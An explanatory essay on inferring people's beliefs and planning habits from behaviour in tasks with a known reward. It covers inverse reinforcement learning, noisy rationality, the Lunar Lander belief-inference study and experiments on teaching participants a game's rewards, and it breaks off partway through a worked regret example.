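# Getting people to pursue a specified reward, and what their behaviour then reveals about how they think

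## Why inferring a person's thinking needs a known goal

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what a person wants, believes or plans from what the person does. They might ask what drivers care about when choosing a route, or how likely a tennis player thinks a serve to the left is to win the point. Because they can't observe these things directly, they write down a model in which wants, beliefs and planning habits lead to actions, then search for the wants, beliefs and habits that best explain the recorded actions.

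In machine learning, the best-known version of this is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, such as the score in a game. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from observed behaviour. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as distance, traffic and scenery.

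Most of this work takes people's beliefs as given and infers what they want from their behaviour. A researcher who already knows what someone wants can instead use their behaviour to infer what they believe and how they plan. This requires a task with a known goal and people who actually pursue it.

### Reward, policy, planner and internal model

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome or an action is for the person. It covers points and money, as well as things people would rather avoid, such as effort, which count as negative amounts. A policy is the person's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. A researcher who watches someone for long enough can learn their policy, but has to infer everything else.

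The planner is the process that turns a goal and a situation into a policy. It includes the person's systematic mistakes, such as looking only two steps ahead or giving in to the nearest temptation. The internal model is what the person believes each action will cause, which may differ from the real rules of the task. For instance, people tend to underestimate inertia when they predict how objects move. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that actions that look like blunders can be close to optimal if the person holds such a false belief.

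A compact notation comes from Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*:

policy = D(w, r)

D is the planner, r is the reward, and w is the world: the possible situations, the available actions, what each action really causes, and how long the task lasts. The internal model has no letter. In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah explained that one can treat a person with false beliefs as a planner that receives the true world, swaps in a distorted one, and plans with that. Filan objected that this is odd psychology, since nobody has an exact model of the world in their brain. It works as notation, but D then combines what people believe with how they act on those beliefs, and a researcher who wants the beliefs has to separate the two.

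In a laboratory task, the researcher usually knows w because they designed it, and can observe the policy. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, D and r.

### The impossibility result

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this equation puts no restriction on the reward. For any policy and any reward r, there is a planner D for which D(w, r) equals that policy, because D can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. Someone who walks the long way to work every morning might want to arrive, want never to arrive, or want something unrelated to the walk, and for each of these wants there is a planner that produces the same walk.

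Rival explanations can also involve planners that do respond to the reward. Suppose Anna pursues r without ever making a mistake. Ben's reward is minus r, and he always picks the policy with the worst outcome by his own standard. The worst outcome under minus r is the best outcome under r, so Anna and Ben behave identically in every task. The same problem arises if Anna makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as one that flips the sign of the reward before planning. For any planner, replacing it with its negative and also flipping the sign of the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

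More data will not fix this, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's complete policy. The ambiguity is less severe when the person plans perfectly. In that case, according to a proof that Rawat and Rust cite, watching the person under two sufficiently different sets of rules identifies the reward up to a constant. The same method would not help with Ben, because he would go on imitating Anna under both sets of rules.

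Preferring simple explanations, the "Occam's razor" of the title, doesn't help much either. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation down. One very short explanation gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, plus a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. Ben's explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than Anna's. A sensible account of a real person is long by comparison, because it has to record each bias and its size. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that. The paper gives informal arguments for its conjecture that sensible accounts are long. All of this also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true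 explanation is the shortest. The minus-sign argument needs much weaker assumptions, and I expect a critic would find it the hardest to answer.

The problem also occurs in practice. Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around small grids with seven rewarded squares, and trained a neural network to learn the planner and the reward together, without assuming how well the agents planned. When the agent was a perfect planner, the network predicted 72% of its moves on new grids, while the next best method predicted 64%. But an ideal planner that took the inferred reward as its goal collected less than 3% of the reward available. The network had learned almost nothing about the agent's goal despite making the best predictions, so a good fit to behaviour does not show that the explanation is right.

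Inferring how a person thinks from their behaviour requires assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and note that people must already share some of them, because they constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. One option is to assume that people plan fairly well and infer the reward they are pursuing. Another is to assume that they are pursuing a particular known reward and infer their beliefs and planning.

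### Noisy rationality

The usual way to assume that people plan fairly well is noisy rationality, also called the Boltzmann model. People choose better actions more often, with

probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action / σ)

where the value counts everything the person expects to follow from the action, and σ sets the amount of noise. With σ near zero the person almost always takes the best action. With a very large σ they choose almost at random.

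The noise can be read in two ways, both of which give the same formula. It can stand for the person's slips or, as economists usually prefer, for a part of the reward that the researcher can't see and that varies from moment to moment around an average of zero. In the second reading, the person always takes the best action.

Noisy rationality doesn't account for mistakes that people make every time. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student misjudged how long the work takes. A model that assumes noisy rationality tends to treat a repeated misjudgement like this as a preference, as if the student had wanted to lose sleep and finish late. If the researcher knows that the student wanted to meet the deadline, the same behaviour suggests a false belief about the work.

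### A choice between two paths

A small example shows how much knowing the reward helps in inferring a person's thinking. Reaching a goal adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and falling into a pit subtracts 10. A short path takes 2 steps, but the person believes it has probability p of ending in the pit instead of at the goal. A safe path takes 6 steps and always reaches the goal.

The short path yields 10 − 2 = 8 if it goes well and −10 − 2 = −12 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 8(1 − p) − 12p, or 8 − 20p. The safe path is worth 10 − 6 = 4. Someone who plans well takes the safe path when 4 is more than 8 − 20p, or when p is above 0.2. From one choice by such a person, the researcher can infer whether they believe p is above 0.2, even if they never stated that belief.

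If the person is noisily rational, repeated choices give an estimate of p instead of a bound. The log odds of choosing the safe path equal (20p − 4)/σ. If the person takes it three times out of four, p is about 0.25 when σ is 1 and about 0.31 when σ is 2. So the researcher also needs a rough estimate of the noise, σ, perhaps from choices with no pit.

Now suppose the researcher doesn't know how much this person minds each step, which we'll call c. The person takes the safe path when p is above c/5, and c could be anything. Someone who barely minds walking will take the detour to avoid a 1% risk, and someone who enjoys walking will take it even if they are certain the short path is safe. Taking the safe path is therefore compatible with every value of p from 0 to 1.

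The inference also depends on the person planning well. A person who has exactly the stated reward but reliably picks the worse path would choose the safe one only if they believed p was *below* 0.2. Knowing the reward therefore reduces what we have to assume, but we still have to assume something about planning.

Real tasks involve many beliefs at once, and here a count of unknowns is useful. In a task with 10 situations and 3 actions, a policy contains 20 free numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, the explanation behind it contains 321: 20 for the reward, 300 for beliefs about what each action causes, and 1 for how much the person discounts the future. Knowing the reward removes only 20 of them, which sounds like poor value. The gain comes from repetition. If the same person, with the same beliefs, does a second task with a different known reward, the researcher gets 20 new numbers and no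 new unknowns. If the second reward is unknown, it brings 20 unknowns of its own and the gap never closes. (Counting is only a rough guide, since some of the new numbers may repeat old information.)

Researchers can also make the problem easier by restricting the beliefs they consider. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers that assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and put some structure on the servers' beliefs. The study recovered how servers think each serve direction affects their chances of winning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might still take when its behaviour only partly identifies its model of the world.

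There is a positive theorem to set beside the impossibility result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy in which any two give the third. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their own result recovers a model of the environment from the policy and the goals. Their procedure gives an agent a series of either-or goals and notes which alternative it goes for, since a competent agent goes for the one it has a better chance of achieving. The estimate of each probability P then has an error of at most

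√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an even chance, a perfect agent and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1. In this form the theorem recovers the real rules of the environment. If one assumes instead that the agent is competent by the lights of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, false beliefs included, which is the version that matters for studying people.

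The theorem is about agents that adopt whatever goal they receive. Programmers can train software to do that, but a person might not adopt the goal.

### The specified reward and the pursued reward

The specified reward is the score or payoff rule that a researcher or employer sets for someone to maximise. The pursued reward is what the person's behaviour actually aims at. A simple way to relate them is

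pursued reward = k × specified reward + private motives

where the weight k says how much the person cares about the score, and the private motives are everything else they care about in the task: effort, boredom, curiosity, pride, fairness. Someone on the two paths might want to get the session over with, or might want to see what happens in the pit.

If there are no private motives, the size of k hardly matters to a perfect planner, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. It matters under noisy rationality because behaviour depends on k divided by σ. A person who cares little about the points can then look exactly like one who cares a lot but often makes mistakes, and each choice either person makes carries little information. At k = 0, behaviour reflects only private motives.

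The effect of private motives depends on their size relative to k. A whim that favours the short path on one trial and the safe path on the next does little harm, because it behaves like the economists' unobserved, zero-average part of the reward and σ can account for it. But a steady dislike of long walks pushes every choice towards the short path, and a researcher who overlooks it will mistake it for a belief about the pit.

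In a known-reward task, the analyst assumes that the pursued reward equals the specified reward. Shah told Filan that having such tasks was "unrealistic in practice", though useful for building intuition. Filan thought it was much less realistic than it first sounds, because one often knows roughly what people want, but the method requires knowing *exactly* what they want. He thought careful payment in experiments could come close. Even in professional tennis, which is about as good a natural case as one could hope for, a server might save some energy for the next set.

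Methods that recover plans and beliefs in this way take the known reward as an input. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without it, but that in practice this usually makes the right internal model too hard to learn. People's private motives have to be negligible or known. Calculations on the recorded behaviour cannot ensure this, so someone has to arrange it beforehand by getting people to understand the specified reward and giving them enough reason to care about it.

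## Recovering plans and beliefs from tasks with a known reward

Researchers can use tasks with a known reward to learn how people choose, then apply what they learn to tasks where people's goals are unknown. The simplest method fits a single number for how noisy people's choices are. Reddy and colleagues fit what a person believes about the rules of the task. Shah and colleagues try to fit the whole planner, including any mistakes in it.

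A richer model can capture mistakes that a simpler one misses, but it needs more behavioural data and more tasks with known rewards. Sometimes a little knowledge of the goal is enough. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier driving study that estimated people's skill using only the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad.

### One number for how noisy people are

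Computer scientists usually write noisy rationality in terms of a rationality level β, which equals 1/σ. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(β × value of the action), so a higher β means less noise.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two routes, A and B, and A is worth 2 points more. The chance that they choose A is 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). If they choose it 88% of the time, β is about 1, and if they choose it 73% of the time, β is about 0.5. We can estimate β only because we know the difference is 2. The choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference, so a difference of 20 points and a β of 0.1 would fit the 88% just as well.

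Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, bring in the known reward through a separate calibration phase. They show a person a reward function, ask for choices that score well under it, and look for the β that maximises

β × (value of the chosen option) − log Σ exp(β × value of each option)

summed over all the choices. This is the log of the probability that someone with rationality level β would choose as the person did. The researchers know every value in it, so β is the only unknown. They then hold β fixed while they infer a new reward from new choices. They point out that one could also fit β without a known reward, by averaging over all the rewards the person might have, but they chose the simpler route.

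Much earlier work skipped this step and set β to 1 or some other convenient value. The harm depends on the direction of the error. If a person's choice falls short of the best option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall). For a slip that loses 3 points, this limit is about 5% when β is 1 and about one in three million when β is 5. A researcher who wrongly assumes that β is 5 will therefore take a single slip as near-proof that the person wanted something else. Underestimating β is safer. If the person never slips, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the researcher assumes, and too low a value only makes the researcher less sure of it.

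*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a newer method. With little data, the method did best when it assumed that the simulated experts were less rational than they were. The paper also notes that most current Bayesian methods like this one, which track how likely each possible reward is, still need their designers to choose β, and leaves estimating β to future work. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of feedback, simulates the feedback with preset values of β.

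Fitting a single number, β, can also compensate for some mistakes that are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was worth a set number of points. They measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that one loses by acting on the inferred reward. When the simulated people were short-sighted and also fixated on the most intense moments, assuming β = 1 gave a regret of 0.37. Fitting β reduced it to 0.11, not far from the 0.05 obtained with a perfect model of both biases.

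Fitting β didn't help when the simulated people were optimists, who overestimated the chance that their actions would turn out well. The best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value from calibration was a poor guide to the next task. When the optimism was strong, noisy rationality couldn't reproduce the behaviour well with any of the rewards tested. I would expect this, because β describes random errors and an optimist's errors are all in the same direction.

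Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, each on five reward functions. For each reward, a participant gave five demonstrations, steering a marker with the arrow keys, and made five comparisons, each time choosing the better of two routes. The demonstrations were hard because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the participant pressed nothing. The researchers treated each reward in turn as unknown and fitted β on the other four. The fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly (p = 0.34).

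The benefit was clearest when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). A noisy demonstration is a haphazard pick from a huge number of routes, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can put two informative routes side by side. A researcher who knows β for each kind of feedback can tell when to switch from demonstrations to comparisons.

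All of this assumes that the seven participants cared about the points on the screen. They had instructions, unlimited practice and a running score, but the researchers paid them for their time rather than their score. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes one can "incept" a reward into a person's head. They cite a driving simulator where similar calibration worked well, but expect it to be difficult in some other settings.

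If participants are bored during calibration, their choices will look noisy and the fitted β will be too low, which is the safer error. The more dangerous error occurs when participants enjoy calibration but are bored by the later task. The fitted β is then too high for the later task, and the researcher mistakes careless slips for preferences.

A single β also treats all of a person's choices as equally reliable. Developers often make this assumption when they train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each choice:

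β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, θ is the threshold at which the choice starts to lose much of its weight, and k controls how sharply the weight falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is about 0.98 for a choice with D = 0.1 and about 0.02 for one with D = 0.9.

They tested the method on questions with a known best answer, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. Nobody had to adopt a calibration reward, but the method still relies on known answers, which serve the same purpose as the known reward in Ghosal and colleagues' work. The researchers used those answers to choose k and θ, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the language model's judgements.

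### Beliefs about the rules

The simulated optimists had a false belief about what their actions would cause. Reddy and colleagues try to recover such beliefs directly. They assume that a person acts almost optimally given their own internal model of what their actions will cause, and look for the model that makes the recorded actions most likely.

They write the internal model as T, which gives the probability the person assigns to each next situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. If R is the known reward, the value of an action is

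Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This is the soft Bellman equation. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of wherever the person expects to end up. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of being in a situation is

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over the available actions. An ordinary Bellman equation would use the value of the best action here. The "soft" version comes out slightly higher: if two actions are worth 4 and 2, V is 4.13. The person then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which is noisy rationality with β fixed at 1.

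One can learn the real rules of a game by recording what happens after each action. The recording won't reveal what a player believes the rules are, because it shows the player's actions but not what the player expected to happen next. Reddy and colleagues infer these beliefs using Q, the value the player places on each action in each situation. Beliefs and rewards determine Q, and Q determines how likely each action is. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, works backwards from actions to beliefs. It fits a separate Q for each task, because each task has its own reward, but a single T, the player's beliefs about the rules, for all of them.

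For task i, let δᵢ(s, a) be the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The algorithm minimises

cost = Σ −log(probability of each recorded action) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum is small for any Q values that make the recorded actions likely, so by itself it does not constrain the inferred beliefs. The second sum is a penalty, weighted by the constant ρ, that ties Q to the known rewards and the internal model. When a task has infinitely many situations, the algorithm computes the penalty on a random sample of them.

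The known reward enters only through the penalty, and the equations show why it matters so much. If R were free to vary, one could choose any internal model at all and then set

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average of V(s′) under that model)

The gap would be zero everywhere and the fit to the recorded actions would be as good as before, so every internal model would explain the behaviour equally well. This is consistent with the trouble Reddy and colleagues had when the rewards were unknown.

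Knowing the reward on a single task isn't enough either. If someone is trying to reach a target square on a grid with the arrow keys, for example, the algorithm can explain any key press perfectly by attributing to them the absurd belief that the key would take them straight to the target.

This kind of absurd explanation is harder to sustain with more tasks. With two targets it might still work, because the person could believe that "left" jumps to one target and "up" to the other. But one of the simulations by Reddy and colleagues had 49 possible targets and only four keys. A key pressed in a given square can lead with certainty to only one place, so the explanation fails for most of the targets. The recovered internal models became more accurate as the number of tasks grew.

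Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, which amounts to assuming that the person has mixed up the keys. This restriction helped when a simulated user mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, but was less reliable when the mix-up changed from square to square.

Another simulated user steered a point towards a target as if there were no inertia and each key press set the point's speed directly. The keys actually controlled acceleration, so the user kept overshooting. The algorithm recovered this false belief. The researchers then tried to infer unknown rewards in a grid task with mixed-up keys. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew the real rules, inferred the wrong rewards. The same method inferred the right ones when it used the recovered beliefs.

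#### The Lunar Lander study

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites counted as a separate task with its own known reward. The reward included a large bonus for landing between the flags and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen, with smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site. Participants learned the rules, practised for 9 to 18 rounds, and then played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between players.

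The algorithm weighed 100 random versions of the game's physics by how well each explained the players' actions, rather than building an internal model from nothing. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The speed that best explained people's play was slower than the real one. Without help, players flew as if they underestimated gravity, and often hit the ground.

The assistance used this slower internal model. When a player pressed a key, the program calculated where the lander would have gone next in the slower game and took whichever real action would bring it closest to that position and motion. This didn't require knowing which site the player was aiming for.

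With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The lander's average speed fell by 30%, and players' actions per minute rose from 18 to 84. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

These are large effects for such a small study, and they show that the inferred model was useful. It is less clear whether the players believed that the game ran slowly. Someone who knew the true speed but reacted late might fly in much the same way, and the assistance would probably help them too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real rules but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too demanding. They had no independent measure of the players' beliefs, so the success of the assistance is their main evidence that the inferred beliefs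 are accurate.

The players' goals are another possible source of error. The algorithm assumed that players' dislike of speed and tilt exactly matched the penalties in the reward. A player who enjoyed flying fast would press the thrusters in ways the algorithm could explain only by a false belief, perhaps that the game was slow.

The method also assumes that the internal model stays the same. This may have been roughly true here, since the players tended to disagree that they had improved during the unassisted rounds (3.08 out of 7). But in many tasks, people are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who chooses noisily according to their current estimates of what each action is worth, and whose estimates improve. It assumes that the total error in these estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices. If the total grows like the square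 root, for instance, the average error after 10,000 choices is a tenth of what it was after 100. The researcher can then explain early mistakes by ignorance instead of a fixed false belief.

People may also be wrong about what has already happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who judges an AI system's behaviour after seeing only part of it. For each observation the judge might make, the model specifies the probability they assign to each sequence of events that could have produced it. Suppose a judge sees a lander resting between the flags but didn't see the descent. If they assume the landing was gentle, a high rating expresses approval of gentle landings, even if this one was rough.

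Psychologists have studied similar problems under the name Bayesian theory of mind. As Rawat and Rust describe it, this work treats a person as a planner who sees only part of the world and may have false beliefs about it. They also describe economic models in which gathering information has a cost, and researchers can infer both that cost and the reward from people's choices. On that view, some of the lander players' errors might reflect a reasonable decision not to keep track of everything at once.

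### The whole planner

Noise and false beliefs don't explain every mistake people make, and a researcher may not know in advance what other kinds to expect. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data.

They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning method called value iteration. This method repeatedly updates the value of each square on a grid, using the reward there and the values of the squares the agent could reach next. The network follows the same pattern, but training can change how it does each update, so it can learn to imitate either a good planner or a biased one.

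In their known-reward method, they first gave the network 7,000 policies together with the rewards behind them, and adjusted it until its output matched the policies. They then froze the network and, for each of 1,000 further policies, adjusted the rewards on the grid until the network produced the observed behaviour. The method assumes that a person plans in the same way across all the tasks.

The demonstrators were simulated. One planned perfectly, and five had a bias. Two of these overvalued immediate rewards. The "naive" one didn't foresee giving in to temptation, while the "sophisticated" one took detours to avoid it. Of the other three, one looked only a short way ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would work, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

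Shah and colleagues compared this method with several that did not use known rewards. For one, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They trained the network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator. For two others, they trained the network to imitate either a noisily rational (Boltzmann) planner or an optimal one, then left it unchanged. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measuring the percentage of the possible true reward this collected, which the table shows.

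| Basis of the inference | Average of all twelve | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with noise | Naive, with noise | Overconfident, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rewards on 7,000 tasks | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 | 79.2 |
| Demonstrator assumed close to optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 | 86.3 |
| Demonstrator assumed noisily rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 84.1 |
| Demonstrator assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 | 7.0 |
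| Neither known rewards nor near-optimality | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact model of a perfect planner, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 | 8.7 |

The method failed when it had neither known rewards nor the assumption of near-optimality. Known rewards did best on average, but they beat the assumption of near-optimality by only about 3 percentage points. Shah told Filan he had expected them to help much more.

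The whole advantage came from two of the twelve demonstrators, the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated planners. Using known rewards raised the score by about 22 points for each of these. Across the other ten, it scored slightly lower on average than assuming near-optimality (87.7% against 88.4%).

One likely reason is that the near-optimality assumption was mostly true. Shah and colleagues point out that the method built on it also started with a network that could already plan well, because it had been trained on simulated perfect planners. The known-reward method had to learn planning from scratch.

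The scoring may have hidden some differences too. Shah told Filan that success depended mainly on finding the square with the largest reward. A demonstrator who reaches that square by a clumsy route still shows where it is, so a researcher can often find it without understanding the clumsiness. I expect knowing the planner would help more in a task where the details of the route mattered more.

Using a network to model the demonstrator's planning lowered the score. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact model of the demonstrator's planning, and the score rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. That 11-point gain is more than three times the average benefit of knowing the rewards. The network did only ten rounds of updating on a 14 × 14 grid, and Shah told Filan that this was probably too few for it to represent value iteration exactly.

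In these grids, ignoring a demonstrator's bias often did little harm to the inference, but ignoring noise could ruin it. The exact model, which assumes the demonstrator always makes the best move, scored between 96% and 99% for four of the five biased planners without noise, and 87.5% for the short-sighted one. With noise, its score could fall to 8.7% even for a demonstrator with no other fault, because it has to treat each stray move as the best one.

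By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed with Filan that noisy rationality is a reasonable default. Shah reasoned that a useful model has to give every action a decent probability and rank better actions above worse ones, and that noisy rationality does both.

These simulations also leave out the difficulty of getting someone to adopt a goal. Shah and colleagues chose simulation partly to check the inferred rewards against the true ones, and they describe the lack of real people as a core limitation. The experiment shows what one could do with known rewards but not how to obtain them, and Shah thought that having them was unrealistic in practice.

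### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues keep the known rewards but drop the planner, and train a neural network on pairs of behaviour and reward to predict the reward directly from behaviour. They reran the grid experiment with the same total of 7,000 known-reward tasks, using 5,000 for training and 2,000 to check progress. Their method matched or beat the known-reward method of Shah and colleagues for all twelve demonstrators, and came close to the maximum score.

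The known rewards evidently contained more information than the original method extracted. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the method fell short because it had to learn an approximate planner and then work backwards through it.

They also prove that, under standard technical assumptions, the method approaches the best possible inference as the training data grow. The people (or programs) whose rewards it infers must behave in the same way as those in the training data, but their behaviour doesn't have to be sensible. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. A new arm trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, where 1 means being at the goal throughout and 0 means getting no closer than the start. An arm trained on the true reward scored 0.96. The method would also work for Ben, who always does the worst thing by his own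 standard, because the training data would include his real goals.

In a harder task, the robot had to pick up an object and move it to a destination. The demonstrations were only gestures towards the destination, in which the arm never touched the object. Training on the inferred reward still gave a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward. Methods that tried to imitate the gestures scored zero or less.

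The network outputs only a reward, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand people. It might correctly infer that a lander player wants to reach the left-hand site without showing whether the player misjudges gravity or reacts late. That may be enough for a company that wants a helpful robot, but a psychologist who wants to know what the player believes would still need something like the method of Reddy and colleagues.

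It also needs a lot of data. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with up to 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. The score for picking up and placing an object after misleading demonstrations fell from 0.78 to 0.50 with 80 tasks, and to 0.02 with 80 tasks and only 100 labels per task. Reaching for a goal needed less data, and still scored 0.79 with 80 tasks and 1,000 labels per task. The simulator supplied all these labels, along with demonstrators who had exactly the goals it recorded. To collect the same data from people, a researcher would have to get them to adopt 80 different goals for the easier task, and perhaps more than a thousand for the harder one.

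## Explaining the reward so that people understand it

To collect behaviour under a known reward, a researcher first has to explain the reward to participants. They read a description, usually practise, often answer test questions, and then have to remember the reward and use it during the task. They can misread a rule, forget part of the reward, or replace all of it with something simpler, such as "get to the exit". An analyst who doesn't notice the mistake will explain the behaviour in some other way. Using the method of Reddy and colleagues, for example, the analyst would attribute it to a false belief about how the game works.

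### Teaching the rewards of a delivery game

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people the exact rewards of a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10 × 10 map. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the round. Each move costs $1 in petrol on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares also hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. If the van drives into a house, it stays where it is, but the player still pays for petrol.

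The instructions avoided technical terms and told participants to maximise the van's profit. Between pages of instructions, participants drove the van on small maps that each taught one or two rules. They then drove two rounds on the map from the main part of the study. The profits existed only inside the game, and everyone received the same $5 for taking part.

Many participants still failed the checks that followed. Knox and colleagues gave a seven-point survey at the end and removed 58 of the 143 participants, mostly or entirely for scoring below 4.5. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a path on which the van hit a sheep to one on which it didn't. That left 50 people, about a third of the total, even though they had recruited only workers with an approval rating of at least 99% on earlier tasks.

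In one survey question, participants had to identify the goal of the game. They got full marks for "to maximize profit" and half marks if they also ticked "to get to a specific location". Reaching the destination is most of what a profitable van does, but someone who cares only about that will ignore coins, brick and roadblocks. The wrong answers included collecting as many coins as possible, though coins are only a small part of the reward.

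### Keeping the reward in mind

People may simplify a goal partly because a complicated one takes effort to hold in mind. Molinaro and Collins (2025) studied this effort with a learning task in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*. Participants saw six pictures, one at a time, and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each. In some rounds, a correct press earned "+1". In others, each trial began with an abstract image labelled "goal". A correct press then produced that image, and a wrong press produced a "nongoal" image. In those rounds, participants had to remember which image was the goal to learn from the result.

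In the first experiment, 54 students learned less well from goal images than from points, even when they had a single goal image for the whole round. Their learning got worse as the number of goal images rose from one to four (p < 0.001), even though only one goal mattered on any trial and they had just seen it on the screen. They were equally good at recognising the goal images in all these rounds, so they hadn't simply lost track of which image was which.

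The second experiment kept the number of images fixed and changed the rule that determined which ones were goals. The images were now simple figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some rounds, one feature was enough to tell goals from nongoals. For example, every filled figure might be a goal. In other rounds, the students needed all three features. The 51 students learned the correct keys better when there was a simple rule (p = 0.002), although nobody had told them to look for one.

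Molinaro and Collins suggest that a new goal first takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind, and leaves less room for learning the task. With practice, people compress the goal into a short rule that they can store in long-term memory and apply automatically. In conditions where students recognised goals faster, they also tended to learn better. This fits the explanation, but Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that better learning could instead cause faster recognition, since students who are learning well have more reason to expect a goal image.

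If they are right, remembering what coins and brick are worth leaves participants less attention for planning a route, even when they understand the reward. An analyst could mistake the extra errors for a lasting planning habit. Practice with a stable reward should help. In a further experiment, the goal images stayed the same for the whole session, and participants eventually learned from them about as efficiently as from points. But methods that infer beliefs need the same person to work under several different rewards, which gives each reward less time to become automatic.

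The short rules in these experiments lost no information, because one feature identified every goal. Molinaro and Collins leave open whether people also compress rewards in ways that discard information, like a driver who remembers only the destination and the sheep. But they see a parallel with "value capture", a philosophical term for people's tendency to adopt a simple measure in place of the richer values behind it.

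### Two ways to judge a path

A person who remembers the reward perfectly still has to decide how to use it. After teaching the delivery game, Knox and colleagues showed participants pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and asked which they preferred. Most earlier work had assumed that people prefer the path with the larger summed reward:

summed reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where each r is the reward for one move. Knox and colleagues proposed that people go by regret instead, meaning how much the van gives up by not driving as well as possible:

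regret = V\*(start) − [summed reward + V\*(end)]

Here V\* is the most the van could still earn from a given square. A path with only the best moves has zero regret.

This formula works when each action has only one possible result. In a game with chance, regret is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action taken, summed over all moves. Buying a lottery ticket at bad odds then counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins, whereas summed reward would favour buying the winning ticket.

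Suppose the van is five moves from the destination on ordinary road, so V\*(start) is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A takes two moves towards the destination. Path B takes two moves away from it and picks up a coin on the second move.

| | Summed reward | Still to earn, V\*(end) | Regret |
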